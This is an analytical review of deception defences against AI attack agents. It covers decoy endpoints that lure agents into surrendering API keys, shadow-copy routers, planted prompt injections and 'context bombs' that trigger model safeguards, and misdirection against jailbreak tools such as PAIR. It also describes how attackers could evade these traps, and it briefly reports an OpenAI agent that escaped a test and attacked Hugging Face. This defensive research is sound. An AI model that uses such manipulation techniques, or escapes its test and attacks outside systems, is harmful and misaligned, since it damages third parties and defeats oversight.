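Honey-patches, which date from 2014, deceive the attacker. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* explains them with a few lines of code. A vulnerable program reads item $i$ from a list without checking that the list is that long. An ordinary patch adds the check and aborts if $i$ is too large. A honey-patch adds the same check, but if $i$ is too large it moves the connection to an isolated decoy, and the attacker sees no sign that the exploit has failed.

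Repair and deception don't compete here, because the hard part of either patch is finding the flaw and working out the check, and the honey-patch uses that work for both. The flaw stays closed even if the attacker recognises the decoy. In the terms of Cantelli-Forti and colleagues, the real chance of success through this flaw falls to zero while the attacker's estimate of it, $p_A$, stays high. The alarm should also be reliable, because a normal client has little reason to ask for an item beyond the end of a list.

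The defender has to run the decoy and keep it isolated, since the attacker may be able to run code there. A honey-patch also needs a known flaw. The systems from 2026 are meant for defenders who don't know where the flaw is, or haven't fixed it.

### Fake endpoints beside an open flaw

*AgentTrap* describes an experiment with a web application that has two endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. The real one has an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. The other is a decoy that no normal user would visit but that an agent can find while exploring. A language model writes the decoy's replies, based on how the real application behaves. The replies reveal little at first, but they show stronger signs of a weakness if the agent keeps probing and its requests become more targeted. Eventually the decoy returns a message that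 privileged access requires an API key.

An API key is a secret that identifies a paying customer of an online service, and attacking agents often hold one for the model they run on. If the trap works, the agent fetches this key from its own computer and submits it to the decoy. The defender might then be able to trace the account, although the law limits retaliation.

The test covered eight publicly available attack agents. Each ran three times with each of two models, for a total of 48 runs per condition. Without a defence, the agents exploited the real flaw in 46 runs (95.8 percent). With AgentTrap, they exploited it in 38 (79.2 percent), and the decoy captured a key in nine (18.8 percent).

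| Attack agent | Real flaw exploited, no defence | Real flaw exploited, AgentTrap | Keys captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 |
| pentestagent | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| PentestGPT | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Strix | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| AIDA, Claude Code, pentest-ai, PentAGI | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0 |

Most of the effect comes from CAI and pentestagent when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small, fast model. In all six of those runs, the agent gave up its key and never exploited the real flaw. In the other 42 runs, successful attacks fell only from 41 to 38. CAI instructs the model to check the target's replies for malicious content, but the model didn't treat the request for a key as malicious.

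AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT kept their keys because the Claude models driving them recognised an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Strix kept its key because it runs its tools in a sandbox that has no access to the key, which protects it even if the model is deceived. An attacker could adopt either defence without much difficulty.

Simpler versions of the decoy were less effective. Agents still succeeded in 44 runs when the decoy gave a fixed reply, and in 43 when it tried to get the key after three interactions regardless of what the agent was doing. The fixed reply made attackers use more time and tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), but AgentTrap did not consistently increase either beyond that level.

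### A decoy that grows

AgentSnare also leaves the real flaw open, but its decoy is an entire invented server. A proxy in front of the application adds hints to the application's responses, in page comments, headers and files such as robots.txt that scanners routinely read. The hints advertise a maintenance login that needs no password. An agent that follows them lands on the fake server, which is mostly empty at first.

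When the agent opens something that does not exist yet, a small language model invents it. For example, if the agent asks for a configuration file, the model might make up a database address and an account name. Ordinary software then checks that these details fit everything invented so far, records them, and handles later commands that involve them. The agent can then reread the file, change it or look into the account without running into a contradiction.

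The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed three decoys, and a simulated attacker produced four reactions to each. The decoy that kept the attacker on the fake server most often became a training example.

The main test used 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical web flaws from 2023 and 2024. Each comes with a program that checks whether an attack has succeeded. Four models attacked each application through the agent PentestGPT, with three tries of up to 200 tool calls each. *AgentSnare* counts a flaw as exploited if any of the three tries worked.

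| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 29 of 60 |
| 13 static decoys | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie (scripted honeypot) | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd (replies from a language model) | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 60 |
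| AgentSnare | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 60 |

The attacker failed in 31 of the 60 pairings even without a defence, so only the other 29 provide evidence about the defence. The attacker succeeded in none of those 29 with the defence in place. If those pairings were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 12 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). They are not fully independent, because the four attackers faced the same applications.

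The static decoys had no effect on the outcome. They included false version numbers, trails of fake log entries, and text addressed to the attacker's model. Across six models and six such tactics, static decoys influenced on average fewer than a fifth of the 20 steps that the researchers examined. In the main test, eight of the 13 decoys produced no visible reaction, and the other five delayed the agent by one or two actions. One decoy was a false claim that the server had a user account with a weak password. The agent checked the list of users, found no such account and went back to the real flaw. Static decoys can't keep an agent occupied if it checks what it finds, but they can still serve as alarms.

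AgentSnare held agents for longer, with 49.9 percent of their tool calls going to the decoy, but they kept returning to the real application. They probably still failed there because they had fewer of their 200 calls left for the real flaw and often believed that they had already succeeded. Of the 724 times an agent submitted evidence of success, 648 relied on something from the fake server. Because of the 200-call limit, the experiment can't distinguish between an attacker who would never have succeeded and one who would have needed 400 calls.

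A smaller test examined which parts of the system matter, using a newer attacker that exploited six of the 15 applications when they were undefended. The full system again allowed none. When the small model was left untrained, the attacker exploited three. When a stronger general model, GPT-6 Luna, replaced the small one, the attacker exploited one, or four if the record-keeping software was also removed. *AgentSnare* treats both the training and the record-keeping as essential. The increase from one to four without record-keeping suggests that consistency matters, but the difference between zero and one is too small to show that training the small model works better than using a stronger one.

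### Taking away the choice

AgentTrap and AgentSnare protect the real application only while the agent prefers the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* instead describes a defence that identifies the attacker and then redirects all of the attacker's activity to a copy of the application. The defence has a planning stage and a router.

Before any attack, one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. Another uses the list to design decoy pages, fake endpoints, hints that lead to them, and fake credentials. The router is ordinary software that follows the finished plan and places each client in one of three states:

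- *Normal* clients use the real application.
- A client becomes *suspect* if a request looks like a known type of attack, or if it asks for at least five missing pages within 20 requests. Its requests still go to the real application.
- A client becomes *confirmed* if it uses a fake credential, opens a decoy, or sends an attack to one of the places that the plan marked as likely. That request and all later ones go to the shadow copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret.

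A client can never move back to an earlier state. The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds.

The defence was tested against two attackers. One was Claude Opus 4.8 working as a single agent, and the other was ARTEX, an open-source framework in which several agents cooperate, here running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and by late August criminals and espionage groups were using it in real intrusions. Its author withdrew it in October after this abuse. Both attackers attempted all 40 CVE-Bench tasks, and ARTEX then attempted 20 new tasks that had not been used to design the defence.

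| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | With the static plan | With the plan and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | 0 of 40 (39 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The additions were several stricter router rules and a language model that planted more decoys during the attack. They made no statistically significant difference. With Opus 4.8, compromises fell from five to one, which could be chance ($p = 0.22$), and with ARTEX the static plan had left nothing to improve.

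The fall from 20 to 0 on CVE-Bench should be corrected to 15 to 0, because only 15 of the 20 tasks that ARTEX solved without a defence have a valid run for comparison. One application never started, setup failed for another, and seven runs with the static plan were invalid because ARTEX used a web tool that the rules excluded. None of those seven runs compromised the real target.

Adding the 15 new tasks that ARTEX solved without a defence gives 30 tasks it had shown it could solve. Under the static plan it solved none of them, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate at 11.6 percent. Each task had only one run per condition, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if repeated. ARTEX also kept notes from one task to the next, and in 22 of its 176 runs it saw notes about the same flaw. The result holds without those tasks.

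The researchers also checked whether attacks succeeded on the copy. With the static plan, ARTEX exploited the copy in 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. In those tasks, the defence worked by redirecting a successful attack to the wrong machine. This is the clearest evidence so far that diversion can work against an AI attacker.

The attacker's reports also became less reliable. Across both versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working exploit. In one run it found that a leaked administrator password was a decoy when the login failed, but still reported a planted key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so this effect may depend heavily on the attacker.

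Planning cost about $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The extra language model cost about another $1.80 to $1.90 per attack. The defender also has to keep a second copy of the application running.

### Before the router reacts

The real application is exposed until the router confirms the attacker. The router took a median of six requests and 27 seconds to confirm ARTEX on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs with the static plan, attack requests reached the real application before confirmation, but none worked. In the most extreme run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent address, and the router confirmed it only after 133 seconds, when ARTEX opened a decoy.

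This margin depends on how much an attacker explores. On CVE-Bench, the planning model had identified the vulnerable code in only 22 of 39 applications. In the other 17, ARTEX revealed itself by opening decoys or attacking another place on the list. An attacker who already knows the flaw does not need to explore. The researchers' own exploits for the new tasks took a median of 2.5 requests on easy tasks and three on medium ones, fewer than the router typically needed to confirm that ARTEX was an attacker.

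A rough model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attacker sends $n$ exploratory requests, each with a probability $c$ of confirming it, and then sends an exploit that the router recognises with probability $s$. The exploit reaches the real application with probability

$$(1-c)^n(1-s).$$

A value of $c = 0.11$ gives a median of six requests before confirmation. If the router recognises exploits only where the plan expected them, $s$ might be about 22/39, or 56 percent. With these values, an attacker who explores with 30 requests gets through about 1 percent of the time, one who needs ten about 14 percent, and one who arrives with a finished exploit 44 percent. The model is crude, because real requests differ and some exploits need several steps, but the last attacker is realistic. Anyone can download open-source software such as WordPress or PHP, have a model search it for flaws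 at home, and contact the target only when the exploit is ready.

This might also explain why Opus 4.8 got through five times and ARTEX never did, even though the designers had tuned the defence on Opus. An agent that goes more directly to the flaw sends fewer requests for the router to analyse. The records of the Opus runs don't include the number of requests before confirmation, so this is only a guess.

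The realism of a shadow copy is also a weakness, because an attacker whose exploit works on an exact copy now has a tested exploit for the real application. If the attacker discovers the deception, perhaps because the stolen data turns out to be fake, it can return under a new identity and send the exploit straight away. The router would have no history for this new client. Nobody tested this. In the experiments, the attacker reached the router through a separate entrance, so the router never had to tell clients apart. On the internet, it would have to identify them by something like a login session or a network address, which an attacker can change.

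The defender can learn from the copy too. A successful exploit there reveals a previously unknown flaw, but only the attacker learns of it if nobody is watching. A defender who is watching can patch the flaw (or honey-patch it) before the attacker returns. The shadow honeypots of 2005 included a simple form of this, adding a filter against similar requests when the shadow caught an attack.

Mistakes also do more harm than they did in 2005. Anagnostakis and colleagues could send innocent customers to the shadow because it shared its data with the real service. A copy meant to contain a successful attacker can't share anything with the real service, so a customer sent there by mistake might place an order that never reaches the company. In tests, a program that followed links like an ordinary visitor was classed as suspect in two of 117 runs and never as confirmed, but it did not log in, search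 or upload anything. The legitimate agent that used Ghifiardi's planted key would have ended up on the copy.

### Why the results differ

AgentTrap and AgentSnare both leave the real flaw open, but AgentTrap reduced successful attacks by about a sixth, while AgentSnare eliminated them. This may be partly because AgentTrap's flaw was very easy to exploit. An agent that succeeds in 46 of 48 runs can exploit it whatever it does with the decoy. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of AgentSnare's 15 applications without the defence and none with it.

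The decoys probably matter more than the hints. AgentTrap's decoy ends in a request that a careful model recognises as theft, while AgentSnare's contains no such request and keeps giving the agent more to explore. Cowrie used the same hints as AgentSnare and still left 19 pairings open. Much of AgentSnare's benefit therefore came from what agents found inside the decoy.

Unlike the other two systems, the router depends on recognising each client. A decoy with an easy way in works the same way for every visitor, so an attacker gains little by changing identity, but an agent that ignores the bait can still attack the real flaw directly. The router blocks an agent that has touched a decoy from returning to the real application, but only while it can still recognise the agent.

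The choice of attackers limits all three results. None of the studies used an attacker as strong as GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened network. The main tests also did not include an attacker with a procedure for detecting traps, although the attacker in the Gingerbread experiments was told to be sceptical.

### The missing comparisons

None of the three studies has a hardened arm. *AgentTrap* could easily have included one, since SQL injection has a standard repair. The other two systems are for a defender who doesn't know the flaw and so has nothing to patch. An arm with the official patch would have shown few or no successful attacks, as Ghifiardi's did, but that result wouldn't apply to such a defender.

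That defender can still harden the application. The applications in the 20 new tasks ran with full administrator rights inside their containers, so a hardened arm could have reduced those rights. It could also have used a web application firewall, which blocks requests that resemble known attacks.

The experiment also had no arm in which the same router returned errors to confirmed attackers instead of moving them to a copy, a gap that *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* acknowledges. The router has to recognise the attacker either way, and blocking the client at that moment would have kept it away from the real application just as well. The copy can help only afterwards, by giving the attacker no immediate reason to change identity and by showing the defender the exploit. How much this helps depends on how quickly a blocked attacker would have come back, which the experiment did not measure.

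In the planning stage, a model identified the vulnerable code in 22 of 39 cases for about two dollars per application, although some of these published flaws may have been in its training data. A defender could use the same model to examine each place on its list and fix the flaws it finds, before planting decoys around the rest.

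## Planting text that disrupts the attacker's model

A defender can also plant text to make the model driving the attack quit or lose track of its task. If this works, it disables the attacker, which is the other half of the fourth premise.

An attacking agent repeatedly sends a command to the target, and its model reads the reply and chooses the next command based on everything it has read so far. The defender controls many of those replies, including server greetings, file names, log entries and the contents of decoys, so a sentence in a log file can change what the agent does next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that a defender can redirect an agent this way without modifying the attacker's model.

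Defenders have planted text with four aims:

- *Revealing* an agent, by getting it to do something that neither a person nor a simple bot would do.
- *Stopping* it, so that it refuses to continue or concludes that there is nothing to attack.
- *Wasting its effort* on tasks that lead nowhere.
- *Striking back*, by getting it to run the defender's code on the attacker's machine.

Planted text can be an instruction to the model (a prompt injection), material that triggers the model's safeguards, or a false statement about the target. Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, but an attacker's agent can't ignore every statement about its target.

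### The first attempts

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set out to count the AI agents attacking machines on the public internet. Working with Palisade Research, they modified Cowrie, the scripted honeypot that also appears in AgentSnare's comparison. They added instructions for a language model to its greeting, some of its files and the output of common commands. Simple bots ignore such instructions, so the researchers counted any visitor that followed one as a potential agent. People can follow instructions too, but they need several seconds to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore counted visitors that both followed an instruction and replied quickly as confirmed agents.

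In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, one of which was probably a person, since it often took more than ten seconds between commands. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, showed 16.6 million attempts in December 2025, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed. According to a report on detecting AI attackers by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), attempts had passed 21 million by early 2026, but the numbers of potential and confirmed agents had not changed. The 14 potential agents are attempts rather than separate attackers, and came from only seven network addresses.

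These numbers are weak evidence of how many agents attack real companies. The honeypot imitates an ordinary remote-login service, which mostly attracts indiscriminate scanning. It recognises an agent only if the agent obeys the planted instruction, so a newer model that ignores the instruction looks like a simple bot. The flat count may mean that few agents came, or that those that came no longer obeyed the instruction.

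Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tried to defeat the agents as well as detect them. Their system, Mantis, runs a decoy with an easy way in, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Once a visitor has exploited the decoy, Mantis adds a hidden instruction to the reply. It waits because breaking in shows hostile intent, and because agents were easier to steer when they seemed to be making progress. The instruction leads the agent either to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine or to explore a "tarpit", an endless tree of invented folders with tempting names.

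The tests used three agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three very easy practice machines that the agents usually compromised when Mantis was not running. Mantis succeeded in about 95 percent of runs, and the attackers' success rate fell below 3 percent. It mostly failed when an agent could not break into the decoy, gave up and turned to the real service. Agents caught in the tarpit never left it, though the researchers ended each run after 30 rounds.

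### CHeaT

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied much less on injected instructions. Their open-source tool, CHeaT, plants text in places such as log files, web page comments and file names. It draws on 15 techniques, grouped into six strategies:

| Strategy | Example | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the agent's perception | A false log entry about repairs | Stop or delay |
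| Divert its attention | A version number that suggests a famous flaw | Stop or delay |
| Set lures made for models | A fake password that models and people copy differently | Reveal |
| Overload or confuse the model | Files that refer to one another in a circle | Stop or delay |
| Change its role | Text that triggers the model's safeguards | Stop |
| Get it to run code | A supposed fix that is really the defender's program | Strike back or reveal |

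Eleven of the techniques use misinformation, and only one needs an injected instruction. Adding such instructions to the others usually made them less effective, because models often recognised the manipulation.

False leads can waste an attacker's effort. In one experiment, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the attack agent PentestGPT a task list with one obviously valuable entry, a set of verified login details, and then added useless tasks. Once they had added about 60, the agent chose the valuable entry only around 20 percent of the time, even though the whole list still fitted in the model's memory.

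The main test used 11 practice machines, each with ten planted items. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked every machine three times with the defence and three times without. With the defence, it never found a way in, which is the basis for the claim that CHeaT protected all 11. But without the defence, it broke into only seven machines and completed every stage of the attack on only five. The result is still strong for those seven, but the test can't show whether the defence protects the other four, because the agent failed to break into them even without it.

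CHeaT's individual techniques had average success rates of 55 to 68 percent, depending on the model. These rates are harder to interpret because misinformation counted as successful if it entered the agent's notes, and an agent can write down a false lead and still complete its attack by another route.

### Text that triggers a model's safeguards

Tracebit, the security firm whose canaries detected every agent in its cloud tests, sells decoys and has since added planted text to its product. An alarm alone might not give the defender enough time. In Tracebit's earlier tests, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave about eight minutes' warning (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*).

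A context bomb is a short text, hidden in a decoy, on a subject that a model's developer or provider blocks. When the agent reads it while collecting secrets, either the model refuses to continue or the provider cuts it off. CHeaT included this technique a year before Tracebit, which believed it was the first to use such text defensively. Tracebit added tests in long attacks. Text that stops a model in a fresh conversation usually fails once the model has read tens of thousands of words of other material, so the company tried many candidates and kept the few that still worked.

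Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs in a cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. The agents started with a login that had few privileges. One group of runs had no decoys, and the other had a single decoy secret containing the text. With the text in place, the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator access fell from 57 to 5 percent, and the share in which it completed any attack path fell from 91 to 15 percent. Tracebit gives different headline measures for different models:

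| Model | Measure | No decoy | Decoy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

The topic of the planted text has to suit the attacker's model. Text about dangerous biology stopped the two American models, while topics that are politically sensitive in China worked best on the Chinese ones. No run completed an attack path without setting off the canary.

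The comparison group in the July test had no decoys, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy containing it. Tracebit's next experiment suggests that the text was responsible, because its comparison group had ordinary canaries and agents in that group still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs.

### Wasting the attacker's time

In October 2026 Tracebit extended the name "context bomb" to traps that mislead an agent or keep it busy. Tracebit tested nine of these traps, separately and together, on seven models in 773 runs of up to two hours (*Making attacking agents pay*, 2026). One trap offers encrypted files that the agent can crack in stages, and another is a recovery service that keeps the agent waiting and retrying. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so these results, unlike those from July, don't depend on safeguards.

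| Measure | Ordinary canaries | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Runs that reached an objective at all | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model costs per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Most of the 23-fold increase in cost per objective comes from the fall in successes. Spending per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model. With GPT-6 Astra, the average rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and the extra $16 would deter few attackers seeking a company's data. Tracebit considers it more important to keep attackers from their objectives than to make them spend more time and money.

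Delay can still help if the defender uses it. With the encrypted files alone, GLM 5.3 reached its first objective in all ten runs, but took an average of 31 minutes instead of four. A team that needs half an hour to respond would be in time only if the agent set off an alarm in its first minute or so, but an automated response would have plenty of time.

The most effective single trap may have been a fake report from an earlier security test that described the real targets as canaries. Four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs with ordinary canaries but in only 2 of 40 with the fake report, and some stopped early because they treated the report as accurate. The trap could backfire if an attacker who has read about the technique treats the report as a list of real targets, so listing some real canaries in it would be safer.

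GPT-6 Astra did best against the traps. With all nine in place, it still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Opus, 2 of 10 for GLM and none of 40 for the other four models. The traps did reduce the number of objectives it completed from 2.4 to 1.1 per run, and they lengthened its runs from nine minutes to 81. These times include work it did after reaching an objective, so they don't show how much the traps delayed its first success.

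All the misconfigurations stayed open in both groups, so these tests have no hardened group either. A company that knew about the misconfigurations could have fixed them, which would also have closed those routes to Astra.

In principle, the same approach works outside network intrusions. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes drawing automated scammers into harmless but lengthy tasks, such as endlessly revising their own answers. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads misbehaving web crawlers into a maze of pages.

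### How long planted text keeps working

Injected instructions seem to be losing their effect. Mantis succeeded about 95 percent of the time against 2024 models. In 2025, adding such instructions weakened most of CHeaT's techniques. In 2026, text addressed to the attacker's model failed in both *Say Shibboleth* and the AgentSnare tests. The tests differ too much to give a rate of decline.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from protected models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, so prompt injection is far from solved. But that attacker could see each reply and improve its text over hundreds of rounds. A defender has to plant the text in advance, without knowing which model will read it, and may get only one chance.

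Attackers can get around a defence that relies on the model's safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that context bombs work only on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run their own models without any. Tracebit had not tested models with their safeguards removed. It reached the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and in at least one case the provider's filter seems to have ended the run. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an attacker could run one on rented hardware without that filter. An attacker could also screen replies for forbidden subjects before the model reads them, or restart a stopped agent and tell it to avoid the secret that stopped it.

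Suppose a share $g$ of attackers use a model that the text affects, and that it stops a fraction $s$ of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The share of successful attacks that remains is

$$1 - gs.$$

Tracebit's fall from 57 to 5 percent corresponds to $s \approx 0.91$. If every attacker uses an affected model, 9 percent of the original successes remain. If half do, 54 percent remain, and if a tenth do, 91 percent remain. The defence also lowers $g$, because the attackers it stops have a reason to change models.

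False statements should stay effective for longer than planted instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) explains that current protections look for instructions in untrusted text. One of them cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50 percent to below 2 percent, but these protections largely miss false claims, which don't tell the model to do anything. But the paper also cites a test in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it.

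A lie probably works best when the agent can't check it safely. A code reviewer can check a claim about code by reading the code, and the agent in AgentSnare's tests could look up whether an account existed. But an agent that reads a document saying a secret is a canary can test that claim only by using the secret, which sets off the alarm if the claim is true. Even a capable attacker may therefore reasonably leave the secret alone. Better models would still face this problem, though they may get better at judging whether the document is authentic.

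Attackers can try to filter out misinformation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave GPT-4o several kinds of protection, including training on examples of their own traps. The strictest stopped nearly all the traps but rejected more than 90 percent of genuine information. A combination of methods did better, letting 14 percent of traps work and rejecting 25 percent of genuine information. The researchers consider even this impractical for an attacker, because after ten traps the chance that at least one has worked is $1 - 0.86^{10}$, or about 78 percent.

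That may be too optimistic if the attacker is patient. If an attack needs four genuine pieces of information, the agent has a $0.75^4$, or 32 percent, chance of accepting all four and a 22 percent chance of avoiding all ten traps. Each attempt then succeeds about 7 percent of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds about 76 percent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody responds to the first 19. Planted text without an alarm is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can keep trying.

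Attackers can also limit how much effort a trap wastes. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) developed software that caps the total text an agent's model may process, to protect legitimate agents from this kind of abuse. An attacker could use it too. The cap limits what the attacker pays, but an agent that reaches it inside a trap has still failed, unless the cap makes it abandon that line of attack early and try another.

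Unlike planted text, an ordinary patch closes a flaw to every attacker, whatever model they use, until somebody changes the code. The system still becomes less secure over time, because attackers find other flaws. Planted text can stop attackers who use unknown flaws, but one change on the attackers' side can defeat it everywhere at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that once a widely used agent framework can recognise a honeypot, everyone who uses that framework benefits immediately. Tracebit expects its findings to enter models' training data before long, finds more capable models harder to deceive, and says that its traps will need constant testing.

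A defender who plants text should therefore put it in a canary. When the text stops working, the alarm remains.

### The limits of striking back

Laws against hacking generally apply to victims too. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for self-defence. A bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 would have allowed some countermeasures, but Congress did not pass it. It probably makes little difference that the attacker's own agent runs the defender's code, since criminals who trick people into opening malware break the law even though the victim runs it. A defender who used an API key captured by AgentTrap to look into the account could also be committing an offence.

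Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge these concerns and kept their experiments on isolated machines. They also note that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, where a counterattack reaches nothing of value. Their tarpit avoids both problems because the agent stays on the defender's server.

The machine that a counterattack reaches may also belong to somebody else. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agent attacked from an external code-execution environment, according to PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026). If Hugging Face had struck back at the machine the commands came from, it could have damaged a service whose only connection to the attack was that the agent was misusing it. There was also no criminal behind the attack, since the agent had escaped from a test. Automatic counterattacks leave defenders no time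 to discover such facts. Milder traps can also harm third parties. If an attacker pays for the model with a stolen account, the account's owner is billed for the hours the trap wastes.

Legitimate agents can read planted text too. A company's own assistant might refuse to continue a repair, or believe a false report that a real server is a decoy. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use, and argues that a maintenance agent usually reads one particular secret, while an attacker lists them all. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, as the legitimate agent that used Ghifiardi's planted key shows. Mantis's rule of waiting until a visitor has broken into a decoy protects legitimate agents better, though the text would still affect a security tester the company had hired.

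Planted text can also disrupt the investigation after an attack. The logs may contain everything the agent read, and if investigators use a model to analyse them, the text may make that model refuse to continue or accept false statements, as it did the attacker's. The defender should keep a list of all planted text so that investigators can remove it from the logs before a model reads them.

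## Misleading answers compared with refusals in defending AI models

Text planted in a network to mislead an AI attacker has to work on a model that the defender doesn't know and may never see again. When the target is itself an AI model, the defender has one advantage, because the target's replies are the attacker's only feedback in the search for a harmful reply. The defender diverts the attack if the search settles on a harmless reply and stops looking for a harmful one.

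### What a refusal gives away

In PAIR, a widely used jailbreak program, one language model writes a prompt for a forbidden goal and sends it to the target. A judge model scores the reply from 1, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 10, for a full answer to the forbidden request. The first model then uses the score to rewrite the prompt, and the process repeats until a reply scores as a success or the attempts run out. GPTFuzz keeps a pool of prompt templates and repeatedly varies those that score well, and AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies that it can reuse for other goals.

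A judge can easily recognise a refusal, but it is much harder to tell whether a cooperative reply contains instructions that would work. The misdirection that Soosahabi and Namsani propose forces the judge to do the harder task.

Refusals may also help an attacker's search improve its prompts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, examined PAIR attacks on a model behind a filter. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12 percent had done so after the first attempt, 36 percent after the third and all of them after the fifth. They conclude that early refusals guide the attacker to better prompts. But the share had to reach 100 percent because failed attacks were excluded, and even a search that learned nothing would be more likely to succeed the longer it ran.

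### How many apparent successes are real

Soosahabi and Namsani analyse one cycle of a search, in which the program sends a batch of prompts, the judge shortlists the best replies, and a person checks some of them. They use these quantities:

- $q$ is the share of prompts that would get a harmful reply from the target if nothing protected it.
- $\beta_D$ is the defence's miss rate, the share of harmful replies it lets through. $\alpha_D$ is its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies it flags.
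- $\beta_A$ is the share of harmful replies that the attacker's judge overlooks, and $\alpha_A$ the share of harmless ones that it mistakes for successes.
- $K$ is the number of shortlisted replies that the attacker can check.
- $\gamma$ is the chance that a misleading reply fools the judge.

Suppose first that the defence replaces every flagged reply with a refusal, and that the judge always recognises refusals. A reply can then reach the shortlist in two ways. Either it is harmful, the defence misses it and the judge recognises it, or it is harmless, the defence lets it through and the judge gets it wrong. Let $W$ be the share of all replies that get there in the first way, and $F$ the share that get there in the second:

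$$W = q\,\beta_D\,(1-\beta_A), \qquad F = \alpha_A\,(1-\alpha_D)\,(1-q).$$

The share of the shortlist that truly works is then

$$\eta = \frac{W}{W + F}.$$

If each reply the attacker checks works with probability $\eta$, the chance that at least one of $K$ works is

$$1-(1-\eta)^K.$$

This is an upper bound for the cycle, because the shortlist may contain fewer than $K$ replies.

With misdirection, the defence still flags and replaces a share $R = q(1-\beta_D) + (1-q)\alpha_D$ of all replies, but the judge now accepts a fraction $\gamma$ of the replacements. The numerator stays the same and the denominator gains a third term:

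$$\eta = \frac{W}{W + F + \gamma R}.$$

For an example with invented values, let $q = 0.2$. The defence misses 5 percent of harmful replies and flags 2 percent of harmless ones. The judge overlooks 10 percent of harmful replies and wrongly accepts 2 percent of harmless ones. Misleading replies fool it 70 percent of the time, and the attacker can check five candidates. Out of 10,000 prompts, these replies reach the shortlist:

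| Type of reply | Number | Shortlisted, with refusals | Shortlisted, with misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, missed by the defence | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless, let through | 7,840 | 157 | 157 |
| Flagged and replaced | 2,060 | 0 | 1,442 |
| Share of the shortlist that works ($\eta$) | | 36% | 5.3% |
| Chance that at least one of five works | | 90% | 24% |

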